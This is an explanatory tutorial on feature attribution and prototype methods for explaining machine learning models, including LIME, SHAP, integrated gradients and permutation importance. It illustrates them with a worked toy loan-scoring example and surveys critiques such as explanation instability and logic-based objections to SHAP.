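# Feature Attributions and Prototypes: Explaining Single Predictions and Whole Models

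## What feature attributions and prototypes each show

Feature attributions and prototypes are two ways to explain the outputs of machine learning models. A feature attribution gives each of a model's inputs a number for how much it contributed to one output. A prototype is an example, chosen or learned to represent many cases of a class, that a person can compare with the case being explained. Researchers developed both because many accurate models, such as deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, compute their outputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading the model.

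Here, a model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an output, such as a score or a class label. Training sets the function's internal numbers from past data. A feature is one of the model's input variables, such as an applicant's income, a pixel, or a word. In research on the inside of neural networks, "feature" instead means a pattern that the network has learned to represent, but feature attribution concerns only inputs.

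Explanations of either kind differ in how much they cover. *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) defines a local explanation as one that gives the reasons for a model's decision on a single case, and a global explanation as one that covers a large set of cases or approximates the model's overall logic. In pathology, for example, a local method identifies the features behind one prediction, while a global ranking can reveal which tissue features consistently influence tumour classification across patients (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, 2026).

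Most of these explanations are post hoc, meaning they are computed after the model has been trained. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model, so that the output depends on it. Because a post hoc explanation is a separate calculation, it may not describe the model correctly. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, regardless of how reasonable the explanation sounds.

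### A loan model small enough to check

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on three features: income, debt and years at the current address. The units of income and debt do not matter. The score is 40 + 5 × income − 4 × debt, with a further 12 points off when income is below 4 and debt is above 5. The bank approves any score of 50 or more. Years at address is on the form, but the formula ignores it. Six past customers and a new applicant, Q, look like this:

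| | Income | Debt | Years at address | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 72 | approve |
| Customer 2 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 63 | approve |
| Customer 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 62 | approve |
| Customer 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 19 | refuse |
| Customer 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 10 | refuse |
| Customer 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 44 | refuse |
| Applicant Q | 3 | 7 | 3 | 15 | refuse |

The six customers average 45. Q's score is 40 + 15 − 28 = 27, and the deduction brings it down to 15.

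The bank's one-line formula is a useful test because people can understand it without an explanation method, so they can check any explanation of Q's refusal against the known answer. In the table, years at address has the same value as income for every customer, so a person who saw only the records and the decisions could not tell which of the two the formula uses. The explanation "Q has not lived at the address long enough" would sound sensible to a loan officer and would fit all seven rows, but it would be unfaithful because changing years at address never changes the score.

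Here is how a feature attribution would describe the refusal: Q's score is 30 points below the average of 45, and debt accounts for 16 of those points, income for 14 and years at address for none. A prototype explanation would run: Q resembles customer 4, a typical case among the refusals, who has an income of 3, a debt of 6 and 3 years at the address. (The split into 16 and 14 uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, with the six customers as the comparison.)

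### Four combinations

Feature attributions and prototypes can each be local or global. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) divides post hoc methods into two similar groups: feature-based methods, which quantify the importance of features, and example-based methods, which alter cases or find similar ones. Most attributions are local, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), but an analyst can aggregate many of them to estimate feature importance, a measure of how much the model relies on a feature across many cases. Prototypes become global when a small set of them summarises the model.

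| | Question | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution, local | How much did each feature contribute to Q's score? | Whether Q is a typical case |
| Attribution, global (feature importance) | How much does the model rely on each feature across many applicants? | How the features combine, and which of them settled a given case |
| Prototype, local | Which representative customer does Q resemble? | Which of the shared properties counted |
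| Prototype, global | Which few customers represent the approvals and the refusals? | Where the line between them runs, and which features draw it |

A global explanation does not necessarily apply to every individual. In the loan example in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), income may be enough to explain the decision on one applicant and still have low relevance across the whole model, if the outcomes depend on how features interact. The bank's formula behaves in a similar way. At Q's income of 3, every debt found among the six customers leads to refusal, with a best score of 47, so income alone explains Q's refusal. At an income of 6, the decision also depends on debt, since a debt of 2 gives 62 and approval while a debt of 6 gives 46 and refusal. A single importance figure for income averages over both situations. It also can't show the 12-point deduction, which depends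 on income and debt together.

A local attribution does not show whether an applicant resembles past customers. An applicant with an income of 8, a debt of 7 and 8 years at the address scores 52, so the bank approves. An attribution computed in the same way as Q's gives +19 to income and −12 to debt. Those figures are correct, but they don't show that the bank has never dealt with such a person. The only past customers with a debt above 4 had incomes of 3 and 2. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) describe this gap geometrically. Knowing which dimensions matter does not reveal how densely the data fill the space, and they want prototypes to fill the gap by showing whether a case lies near known examples.

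That check works only if the explanation includes the degree of resemblance, because every applicant has a closest prototype. For the applicant with high income and high debt, it would be customer 2, who differs by 4 in debt and by 1 in each of the other features. Q differs from customer 4 by only one unit of debt. A loan officer who saw "resembles customer 2" and "resembles customer 4" without the distances would take both applicants for ordinary ones.

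A prototype doesn't show which of its features matter to the score. Q and customer 4 have the same income and the same number of years at the address. Only one of these matches matters to the score, but a prototype explanation that presents customer 4's whole record gives them equal standing. In *Alike Parts*, Karolczak and Stefanowski describe this as a lack of detail at the level of features, and note that it gets worse as the number of features rises. A reader might guess which match matters when there are three columns, but has no realistic chance of doing so when there are three hundred.

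One response is to compare pieces of examples. A prototypical part is a representative piece of an example that a model compares with new inputs. In image classification it is typically a patch, so a bird classifier might match a beak or a wing. Researchers have adapted the idea to phrases in text and segments of time series. For tabular data, Karolczak and Stefanowski propose that a part should be a combination of bounded feature values. "Income below 4 and debt above 5" would be such a part. Q shares it with customers 4 and 5, and it does not include years at address. Karolczak and Stefanowski concede that there have been few attempts to build networks that learn such parts from tables, and that most are specialised.

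A further limit of any post hoc prototype is that the model doesn't use it to compute the score. Customer 4 does resemble Q and gets the same decision, but the bank's formula never compares anyone with customer 4. An attribution is closer to the formula's arithmetic, but it too depends on assumptions that aren't part of the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind such methods, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." For example, every attribution needs a point of comparison, and changing it can change the total to be divided among the features. Q scores 30 points below the average customer and 48 points below customer 2.

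Sarpong and Commey also separate attribution from causal effect, meaning the change in a prediction that would follow if somebody intervened on a feature. The loan model shows why they bother. Debt accounts for 16 points of Q's shortfall, yet if Q cut the debt from 7 to the average of 4, the score would rise by 24 points, to 39. The 12-point deduction would disappear entirely, whereas the attribution splits the effect of that deduction between debt and income. An applicant who read the 16 as the reward for paying off debt would have misread it. (Q would still not get the loan.)

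### Where the two ideas came from

The word "prototype" entered this field from the psychology of categories. *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) tested the idea that overlapping attributes hold a category together, against the older view that a category has a definition and everything meeting it belongs equally. Rosch and Mervis asked 400 students to list the attributes of 120 things, twenty from each of six categories such as furniture, fruit and vehicles. In two of the categories no attribute applied to all twenty members, and in each of the other four only one did. Many members shared attributes, but few had all of them. Other people had already rated how well each item fitted their idea of its category, with chair at the top of furniture and telephone at the bottom. The better examples shared more attributes with the rest of their category and, further experiments found, had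 less in common with other categories.

Machine learning borrowed the word "prototype" and narrowed its meaning. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch warned that for natural categories "the prototype" is a convenient fiction that stands for people's judgements of how good an example something is, and that findings about these judgements do not amount to a theory of how the mind processes categories. A prototype method uses an explicit calculation to pick one example, here customer 4, to represent a class that may exist only in the model's outputs.

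Case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that developed in the 1980s, contributed the practice of deciding by precedent. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, define it as solving a new problem by remembering a similar situation and reusing what one knows about it. They trace it to Roger Schank's work on memory and to CYRUS, a program by Janet Kolodner at Yale that answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. In one of their examples, a financial consultant recommends refusing a loan after recalling a company in similar trouble. In another, a physician treats a patient as he treated an earlier one, but the symptoms must prompt the memory, not the patient's hair colour. Years at address is similarly irrelevant in the loan model. A case-based system uses the recalled case to produce its answer, however, so citing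 that case is faithful in a way that citing customer 4 is not.

Attribution has a separate origin in cooperative game theory, which studies how players should divide what they have earned together. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution gives each player their average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, treated the feature values of a single case as the players and the change in the model's prediction as the amount to divide. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a textbook chapter on the method, credits them with introducing Shapley values for this purpose.

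Game-theoretic attributions were designed to fix a specific fault in earlier general methods, which masked one feature at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. Suppose a model returns 1 if either of two inputs is 1, and both are. Masking either input changes nothing, because the other still guarantees a 1, so these earlier methods give neither input any credit. But with both inputs unknown, the chance of a 1 is three quarters. Together the inputs therefore raise the prediction by a quarter, and the game-theoretic division gives each an eighth.

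Masking an input to see what happens is part of a much older practice called sensitivity analysis, in which engineers, economists and environmental modellers vary the inputs of a complex system and study how its output responds. *Position Paper* (2023) argues that interpreting machine learning models is a form of sensitivity analysis and should draw on its larger body of work. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a short history of the field, treats the two as separate fields that share some methods, including Shapley values, but differ in how they handle the distribution of the input data. That difference matters more than whether the fields are separate. In the bank's records, income and years at address always move together, so varying one while holding the other fixed tests the model on customers the bank has never had.

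## Attributing one prediction to its features

To know how much a feature contributed to a score, we need to know what the score would have been without it. The bank's formula has no setting for "income unknown", so every attribution method puts other values into the model and compares the outputs. LIME scores many invented applicants close to Q and fits a straight-line formula to the results. The Shapley method replaces Q's features, in every combination, with those of other customers. Gradient methods use calculus to measure how steeply the score changes with each feature. The three methods give different numbers for Q, and the loan model is small enough to trace each difference to the choice that caused it.

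### LIME: a straight line near one case

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues published it in 2016, and Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, class it as a local linear surrogate: a simple stand-in that only has to match the model near one case. The method first makes many altered copies of the case, by nudging the numbers in a table or deleting words from a text. It runs the model f on each copy z and gives the copy a weight π(z) that shrinks with distance from the original. Then it looks for the linear formula g that makes this sum as small as possible:

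Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for using many features

The coefficients of g are the explanation.

One neighbourhood of Q is a grid of nine equally weighted applicants, with incomes of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 and debts of 6.5, 7 and 7.5. The best line gives +5 per unit of income and −4 per unit of debt, which is the bank's formula without the 12-point deduction. The deduction applies to all nine applicants, so it creates no difference between them. If the grid is spaced one unit apart instead, the deduction doesn't apply to applicants with an income of 4, and the coefficient for income rises to +11 while debt stays at −4. At a spacing of two units, the coefficients are +7 and −6. Each line is the best for its own neighbourhood, but the bank's formula doesn't determine which neighbourhood to use. Whoever runs LIME chooses it, often by accepting the software's default.

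### Shapley values: an average over orders

Shapley values use a population instead of a neighbourhood. The method starts with nothing known about Q, reveals its features one at a time, and records how the expected score changes at each step. A coalition is a set of revealed features, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in coalition S have Q's values and the rest come from background data, here the six past customers.

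The average score is 45 before any of Q's features are revealed. If income is revealed first, every customer keeps their own debt but gets Q's income of 3, and the average falls to 35. Revealing debt then takes it to Q's score of 15. In this order, income accounts for −10 and debt for −20. If debt is revealed first, the average falls from 45 to 33, and income then takes it to 15, so debt accounts for −12 and income for −18. Revealing years at address never changes the average. Averaging over the orders gives −14 for income, −16 for debt and 0 for years at address.

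The general formula, for a model with d features and a coalition S of s features, is:

φ(i) = Σ over every S without i of [s! (d − s − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. With three features, it is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other features, and 1/6 when S contains only one of them.

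Shapley proved that this is the only division with all four of the properties that *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) lists: efficiency, symmetry, the null player property and linearity. Efficiency means that the contributions add up to the whole difference, here 15 − 45 = −30. Symmetry means that two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same value. The null player property means that a feature that never makes a difference, such as years at address, gets zero. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two parts, its attributions are the sums of the parts' attributions.

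Linearity lets us split each of Q's attributions into a part from the linear terms and a part from the deduction. The average customer has an income of 5 and a debt of 4, so the linear terms contribute 5 × (3 − 5) = −10 for income and −4 × (7 − 4) = −12 for debt. The deduction contributes another −4 for each feature. It lowers Q's score by 12 points, but two of the six customers receive it, so it already lowers the average of 45 by 4 points. Symmetry divides the remaining 8 points equally between income and debt.

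Exact Shapley values can take a long time to compute because the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. Three features make 8 coalitions, and thirty make more than a billion. Vidal and Ferry note that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast on every instance. SHAP, the framework that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, made the approach practical. Its general-purpose estimator, KernelSHAP, works like LIME with a particular choice of weights. It samples coalitions, computes v for each and fits a linear formula by weighted least squares. A coalition of s features gets a weight of (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size, so very small and very large coalitions weigh most. If KernelSHAP uses every coalition, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. TreeSHAP works only on decision trees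 and collections of them. It follows the branches of each tree and reuses intermediate results instead of listing every coalition. This gives exact values quickly, but only for a particular definition of v.

### What to put in place of an unknown feature

The four properties determine how to divide the total for a given v, but not which v to use. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) explains that the background distribution defines what it means for a feature to be missing, and that the choice is between being "true to the model" and "true to the data".

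The calculation above fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. Sarpong and Commey call this the marginal or interventional version. The conditional version uses only customers who share the known values. Q's income of 3 matches only customer 4, whose score is 19, so v(income) is 19. Q's debt of 7 matches customer 5, whose score is 10, so v(debt) is 10. No customer has both a debt of 7 and 3 years at the address, but years and income are equal in every record, so it is reasonable to assume an income of 3, which gives 15.

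| Known about Q | v, filled independently | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 45 |
| Income | 35 | 19 |
| Debt | 33 | 10 |
| Years at address | 45 | 19 |
| Income and debt | 15 | 15 |
| Income and years | 35 | 19 |
| Debt and years | 33 | 15 |
| All three | 15 | 15 |

Feeding the last column into the same formula gives about −7.8 for income, −14.3 for debt and −7.8 for years at address. The score is computed without years at address, yet that feature gets the same attribution as income. This violates no axiom, because years at address is not a null player in the conditional game. Learning that Q has lived at the address for 3 years lowers the expected score from 45 to 19.

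The conditional numbers measure how much each fact would help somebody predict Q's score from the bank's records. They could help an auditor who suspects that a harmless-looking column stands in for a forbidden one. Someone who wants to know what the formula does with its inputs needs the independent version, which assigns years a value of zero. However, the independent version requires the model to score unrealistic applicants. To compute v(income), the method combines Q's income of 3 with the debt and years of each customer in turn. In five of those six hybrids, income no longer matches years at address. The loan formula handles them sensibly, but nothing in the records would train a model to do so. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) points out that the values depend only on the model's outputs for these combined inputs, so bad outputs on the hybrids directly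 affect the explanation.

Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent of one another, so otherwise somebody has to choose between them. The most common SHAP packages use the marginal version, which the original developers favoured for its causal interpretation, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that fixing the mathematical problems with these values introduces further complexity, such as a need for causal reasoning. The loan example partly supports their argument, because whether any of the prediction should be attributed to years at address depends on why that feature tracks income, which can't be determined from the records.

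Whichever version the bank uses, it also has to choose the background data. If it compares Q only with the three customers it approved, income gets −26 and debt −24.7, so income now comes first. The attribution then explains why Q scores below the average approved customer, which is probably closer to what Q would ask than why Q scores below the average of all six customers.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

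The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly, and it takes little compute to calculate for a neural network. At Q the gradient is (5, −4, 0), the same as the coefficients from the narrowest LIME grid. Both miss the most drastic rule in the formula, the 12-point deduction, because Q lies well inside the region where the deduction applies and a small change in income or debt doesn't alter it.

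In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) distinguish such measures of sensitivity from attributions. They tested both on a neural network that forecasts Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations, and found that the families of methods measure different things rather than approximate a single true explanation. They further divide attributions by whether the user chooses the baseline or the method fixes it, as it does when each input is multiplied by its gradient. For Q, this multiplication gives income 3 × 5 = +15 and debt 7 × −4 = −28. Income counts against Q in every Shapley version above but in Q's favour here, because this method implicitly compares Q with an applicant who has no income.

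Integrated gradients make the comparison explicit. The user picks a baseline x′, and the method moves in a straight line from there to the actual case x, adding up the gradient on the way:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For a smooth model, the contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), because the small changes along a path sum to the total change.

The baseline here is the average customer, with an income of 5 and a debt of 4. Along the line to Q the slopes are 5 and −4 except at a single point, so income gets 5 × (3 − 5) = −10 and debt gets −4 × (7 − 4) = −12, for a total of −22. But the average customer scores 49 and Q scores 15, a difference of −34. The missing 12 points are the deduction, which lowers the score all at once when income falls below 4, halfway along the path. The slope is the same on either side of this drop and does not exist at the drop itself, so the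 integral does not include the deduction. Integrated gradients requires a model that is differentiable along the path, and a step violates that requirement. A decision tree's output changes only in steps, so the method would give every feature zero.

Replacing the step with a steep ramp would make the attributions add up correctly, but it would attribute the whole deduction to income, which would get −22 while debt got −12. Debt passes 5 a third of the way along this path, before income reaches 4, so the change in income triggers the deduction. Shapley values with the same baseline average over both orders of changing the features, so they attribute 6 of the deduction to each.

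| Method | Comparison | Income | Debt | Years | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, filled independently | six customers (45) | −14 | −16 | 0 | −30 |
| Shapley, conditional | six customers (45) | −7.8 | −14.3 | −7.8 | −30 |
| Shapley, filled independently | three approved customers (65.7) | −26 | −24.7 | 0 | −50.7 |
| Shapley, one reference | average customer (49) | −16 | −18 | 0 | −34 |
| Integrated gradients | average customer (49) | −10 | −12 | 0 | −22 |
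| Integrated gradients, ramp | average customer (49) | −22 | −12 | 0 | −34 |

Real models show the same spread. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.)

### The same method, run twice

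SHAP can give different explanations of the same prediction from one run to the next, even when the model stays the same. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, call this explanation multiplicity. In their opening example, a neural network trained on German credit records refuses a loan with high confidence. One SHAP run gives the credit amount, the existing credit lines and the loan duration as the top three reasons. A second run on the same network and applicant gives three different reasons: savings, the state of the checking account and credit history.

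Background sampling is one cause, as the loan model shows. If the bank had drawn three of its six customers at random as background data, there would have been twenty possible draws. Debt contributes more than income to Q's refusal in sixteen of them, and income contributes more in the four that include both customer 1 and customer 2. Across the twenty draws, income's contribution ranges from −2 to −26.

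To separate this from the effect of retraining, Hwang and colleagues controlled two random seeds, one for training the model and one for drawing the background data. They varied one seed at a time, made five runs per setting and compared every pair of runs on each case. The study covered four datasets, from 392 diabetes records to about 46,000 from an income survey, and five kinds of model, from decision trees to an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. Each run used 100 background cases, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials. They counted how often two SHAP runs disagreed more than, on average, two rankings made by lightly shuffling a common order.

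When the attributions were compared by numerical size, the share of pairs that exceeded the yardstick rounded to 0%. When they were compared by their top three features, with the FT-Transformer, 24% to 30% of pairs exceeded the yardstick on three of the datasets and 49% did so on Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 borrowers. On those borrowers, even the first-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of pairs, whereas on the diabetes and German credit data it kept its place in about 96% to 97% of runs. The rankings probably change because many features have similar contributions, so a tiny change in the numbers reorders the list. An applicant who gets a letter with the top three reasons would still notice the difference.

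Retraining caused more of the disagreement than the explainer did on the small datasets and less on the large ones, with exceptions for some models. The remedies are only partly satisfactory. A better way of choosing the background cases cut disagreement about the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0%. Summarising the data by cluster centres made repeated runs agree closely, but on explanations that differed from those computed with the full training data. For a decision tree trained on the borrowers' data, 89% of them differed by more than the yardstick, compared with 6% for plain random samples. More background cases would help, but a single run over 9,000 borrowers with 100 cases already took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. High confidence in a prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a single run is one draw from a distribution and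 that people should report the distribution.

A different kind of instability comes from the model itself. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a patient whose fifty nearest neighbours include people of nearly the same age, but age raises the prediction for some of them and lowers it for others. SHAP values can be stable only where the model is stable. If Q's income were 4 instead of 3, the deduction would vanish, and income's contribution would shrink from −14 to −1. Debt's contribution would shrink from −16 to −12, even with the debt unchanged. These changes accurately reflect the formula, and more sampling would not remove them.

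### The logical case against SHAP scores

More computing reduces sampling noise in SHAP's values, but some critics hold that even exact values would mislead. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) start from abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of feature values that guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set.

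Their simplest counterexample has two yes/no inputs, A and B. When A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is. When A is 0, the output is −½ if B is 0 and 1½ if B is 1. The case to explain has both inputs at 1. Fixing A at 1 guarantees the output of 1 and fixing B at 1 does not, so only A is relevant. If the four possible inputs are equally likely, the average output is ¾. Knowing A makes it 1, knowing B makes it 1¼, and knowing both makes it 1. A therefore adds ¼ if it is revealed first and subtracts ¼ if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0. B's Shapley value is ¼, even though B is irrelevant to this prediction.

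Because the two inputs are independent here, the marginal and conditional versions agree, so switching between them does not solve the problem. An earlier paper by the same three, *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), responds to the complaint that such examples are artificial. It proves that arbitrarily many exist for models with yes/no inputs and outputs, and gives examples among continuous models, whose output never jumps. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests a cause: game theory accepts every coalition, but some sets of features perhaps should not count in an explanation.

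The proposed repair keeps Shapley's formula but changes v, so that v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. A then gets 1 and B gets 0, and in general a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The program nuSHAP estimates these scores. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets using rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement) and gives the most weight to the top places. The averages ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of flower measurements. Létoffé and colleagues see "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the datasets with few features but fair for several of the larger ones. The disagreement seems to come from the definition of v. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) tried two averaging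 formulas on a logic-based v. Their overlap with each other was 0.97 on two datasets, Openstack and Qt, while their overlap with SHAP was 0.10 and 0.13.

Defenders of SHAP, quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, reply that scientists have used it extensively and made significant discoveries with it, and that the original paper had over 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues rightly respond that popularity does not establish rigour. Marques-Silva was blunter in a conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), with a slide that reads "Rigorous explainability with LIME/SHAP/Anchors is a myth".

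A better defence is that the two kinds of score suit different questions, as Q shows. An income of 3 guarantees refusal at any debt found in the bank's records, but a debt of 7 does not, since an income of 8 would bring approval. The corrected scores are therefore 1 for income and 0 for debt, even though debt has the largest SHAP value. That zero is right if the question is what guaranteed the refusal, but it doesn't help explain why Q scored 15 rather than 45. The zero for A has a similar explanation, since it is the average of a gain and an equal loss. The null player property only guarantees that a feature without effect gets zero, so a feature that gets zero may still have an effect.

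In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), the critics answer that their idea of relevance follows one that logicians have studied since the 1990s. The idea's long history doesn't show that people who look at a SHAP chart want guarantees. The critics' point about how people read the charts is stronger. Someone who takes a zero to mean "played no part" will be wrong about A, and the usual ranked bar chart encourages that reading.

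The corrected scores also rest on choices. If the bank accepts that an applicant might have a debt of 1, then an income of 3 no longer guarantees refusal, because such a person would score 51. It now takes income and debt together to guarantee it, and each gets ½. For complex models, where checking a guarantee over every possible input is too hard, nuSHAP checks it over a sample, which may be the training data. With the six customers as the sample, any one of Q's values is enough: the only customer with an income of 3 was refused, as was the only one with a debt of 7 and the only one with 3 years at the address. Each feature then gets ⅓, and years at address is back in the explanation. Adding more customers would not help if their income and years stayed equal. (In their own comparison, Létoffé and colleagues gave nuSHAP the artificial cases that SHAP had generated, which avoids this particular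 trap.)

### When the features are words in a prompt

The same definitions apply to a language model, with the words of its prompt as features, but each choice becomes harder, starting with what to explain. Higgs and colleagues note that most of these methods need a single number, and a loan score is one. A language model returns probabilities for the next piece of text and builds its answer piece by piece, so someone must pick a number, such as the probability of the answer "refuse". The attribution explains only that number, not the rest of the reply.

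The analyst can also choose what counts as a feature. Language models read tokens, which may be fragments of words, and a separate contribution for each fragment is hard to interpret. Hwang and colleagues faced a similar problem in tables, where software often splits a feature such as occupation into dozens of yes/no columns, and they computed one value for the original feature. For a prompt, the natural groups are words, sentences or whole documents. Larger groups require less computation because they form fewer coalitions. Four sentences form only sixteen, while twenty words form over a million, and evaluating 1,024 of them covers about a tenth of a percent.

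It is also unclear how to represent an absent word. Deleting it may leave a sentence no one would write, a problem similar to that of the hybrid customers. Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase as a possible reference for a sentence. Another language model could also fill the gap with something plausible, but this resembles the conditional version. The surrounding words often indicate the missing one, and a word may get credit for what it reveals about its neighbours. Integrated gradients have a different problem, because their path runs through the lists of numbers the model uses to represent words, and most points between two words correspond to no word.

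Words also depend on each other more than incomes and debts do. Suppose a model rates the mood of a review at 0 for an empty text, −1 for "bad", 0 for "not" and +0.5 for "not bad". The Shapley values are +0.75 for "not" and −0.25 for "bad". They add up to the score of 0.5, but they don't show that the two words form a single expression of mild praise. Treating the phrase as one feature would show this, but it requires deciding in advance which words belong together.

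### What a report of an attribution has to state

Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between methods to five choices: how to define a missing feature, what to compare the case with, which path to integrate along, which altered cases to count as near, and, for methods that pass the score backwards through a network layer by layer, which rule to use to divide it. They want authors to report the choices that apply to their method. The numbers for Q changed with each of the first four choices.

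The report should also name the output it explains, since a score and a decision can have different explanations. If the method uses sampling, the report should give the number of background cases, the number of runs, and how often the top features changed rank between runs. A claim about credit risk in general, rather than about one trained model, also needs attributions from retrained models, particularly when the dataset is small.

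A short paragraph is enough for a sufficient report on Q. Q's score is 15, and the six past customers average 45. The exact Shapley values over all eight coalitions are −16 for debt, −14 for income and 0 for years at address. The calculation fills in unknown features from those six customers, independently of the known features. It includes applicants whose income and years at address differ, although the bank has no such customers. With three background customers instead of six, income would have ranked first in four of the twenty possible samples. The Shapley values don't measure how many points Q would gain by changing a feature.

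## Measuring which features a whole model relies on

Q's attributions explain one score. An auditor of the bank would also want to know which features the formula relies on across all applicants. "Relies on" can mean several things. Permutation importance and SAGE measure how much of a model's accuracy comes from a feature. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects show how the output changes on average as a feature changes. Mean absolute SHAP values give the average size of a feature's attributions, whether or not the feature improves the predictions.

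### Shuffling one feature at a time

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which combine many decision trees, but it works for any model. The analyst measures the model's error on cases with known outcomes, shuffles one feature's values among the cases, and runs the same model again. The rise in error is the feature's importance. Because the result of a single shuffle depends on chance, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give every case the value of every other case in turn. They then divide the resulting error by the original error. A ratio of 2 means that the error doubled, and a ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature.

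The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so here we count changed decisions instead of errors. Giving each of the six customers each of the six incomes produces 36 applicants, and 13 of them get a different decision from the original customer's. Doing the same with debt flips 5 of 36, and years at address flips none. (Six of the 36 simply get their own value back. Fisher and colleagues leave such cases out, which would make it 13 of 30.)

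A feature's importance depends on both the model and the population, so income ranks first partly because of the formula and partly because of the customers. Raising income from its lowest value, 2, to its highest, 8, adds 30 points to the score before any deduction, whereas raising debt from its lowest value to its highest subtracts only 20. If every customer had an income of 5, swapping incomes would change no predictions, although the formula would still add 5 points per unit of income.

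### The average effect on the score

Permutation importance doesn't show whether more income helps or hurts. Partial dependence does. The analyst sets income to 2 for all six customers, leaves their other features alone, averages the six scores, and repeats this for other incomes:

PD(x) = (1/n) × Σ f(income = x, other features of customer i)

The averages are 30, 35, 44 and 64 at incomes of 2, 3, 4 and 8. The curve rises by 5 points per unit, except between 3 and 4, where it rises by 9.

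The curve rises 9 points between incomes of 3 and 4, but this is an average, and no customer gains that amount. Customers 4 and 5, whose debts are above 5, gain 17 points because they avoid the 12-point deduction, while the other four gain 5. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots draw a separate line for each customer, and *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) explains that the partial dependence curve is the average of those lines. Two of the six lines would jump by 17 points at an income of 4, and an auditor could then look for what those two customers have in common.

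### Why a global ranking does not explain one decision

To get mean absolute SHAP values, the analyst computes the Shapley values for every case, drops the minus signs and averages the results for each feature. For the table, the analyst uses the same background data as before and fills in unknown features independently. The feature "years at address" gets zero throughout.

| | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
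| Customer 1 | +17 | +10 |
| Customer 2 | +12 | +6 |
| Customer 3 | +7 | +10 |
| Customer 4 | −14 | −12 |
| Customer 5 | −19 | −16 |
| Customer 6 | −3 | +2 |
| Mean absolute value, six customers | 12 | 9.3 |
| Applicant Q | −14 | −16 |

With the minus signs kept, both columns would average zero. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, point out that this makes plain averages useless as a global measure. They add that averages of absolute values, here 12 and 9.3, do not add up to any total that the model produces, so they lose the property that made the local values attractive.

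Income matters more overall, both by this measure and by flipped decisions, but debt weighed more in Q's refusal. The formula is the same for everyone, but Q's debt is further from the average than Q's income. The bank would be wrong to tell Q that income was the main reason just because it matters most overall. An auditor who had studied only Q would wrongly conclude that the formula relies mostly on debt. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced SHAP summary plots, which draw a dot for every case, so the average doesn't hide exceptions like Q and customer 3.

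A comparison between local and global rankings should also use the same model output for both. The 13 and 5 count flipped decisions, while Q's −14 and −16 refer to the score. If we count flipped decisions for Q alone, income ranks first after all, because it is the only feature for which another of the six customers' values could reverse the refusal.

### Dividing the model's accuracy

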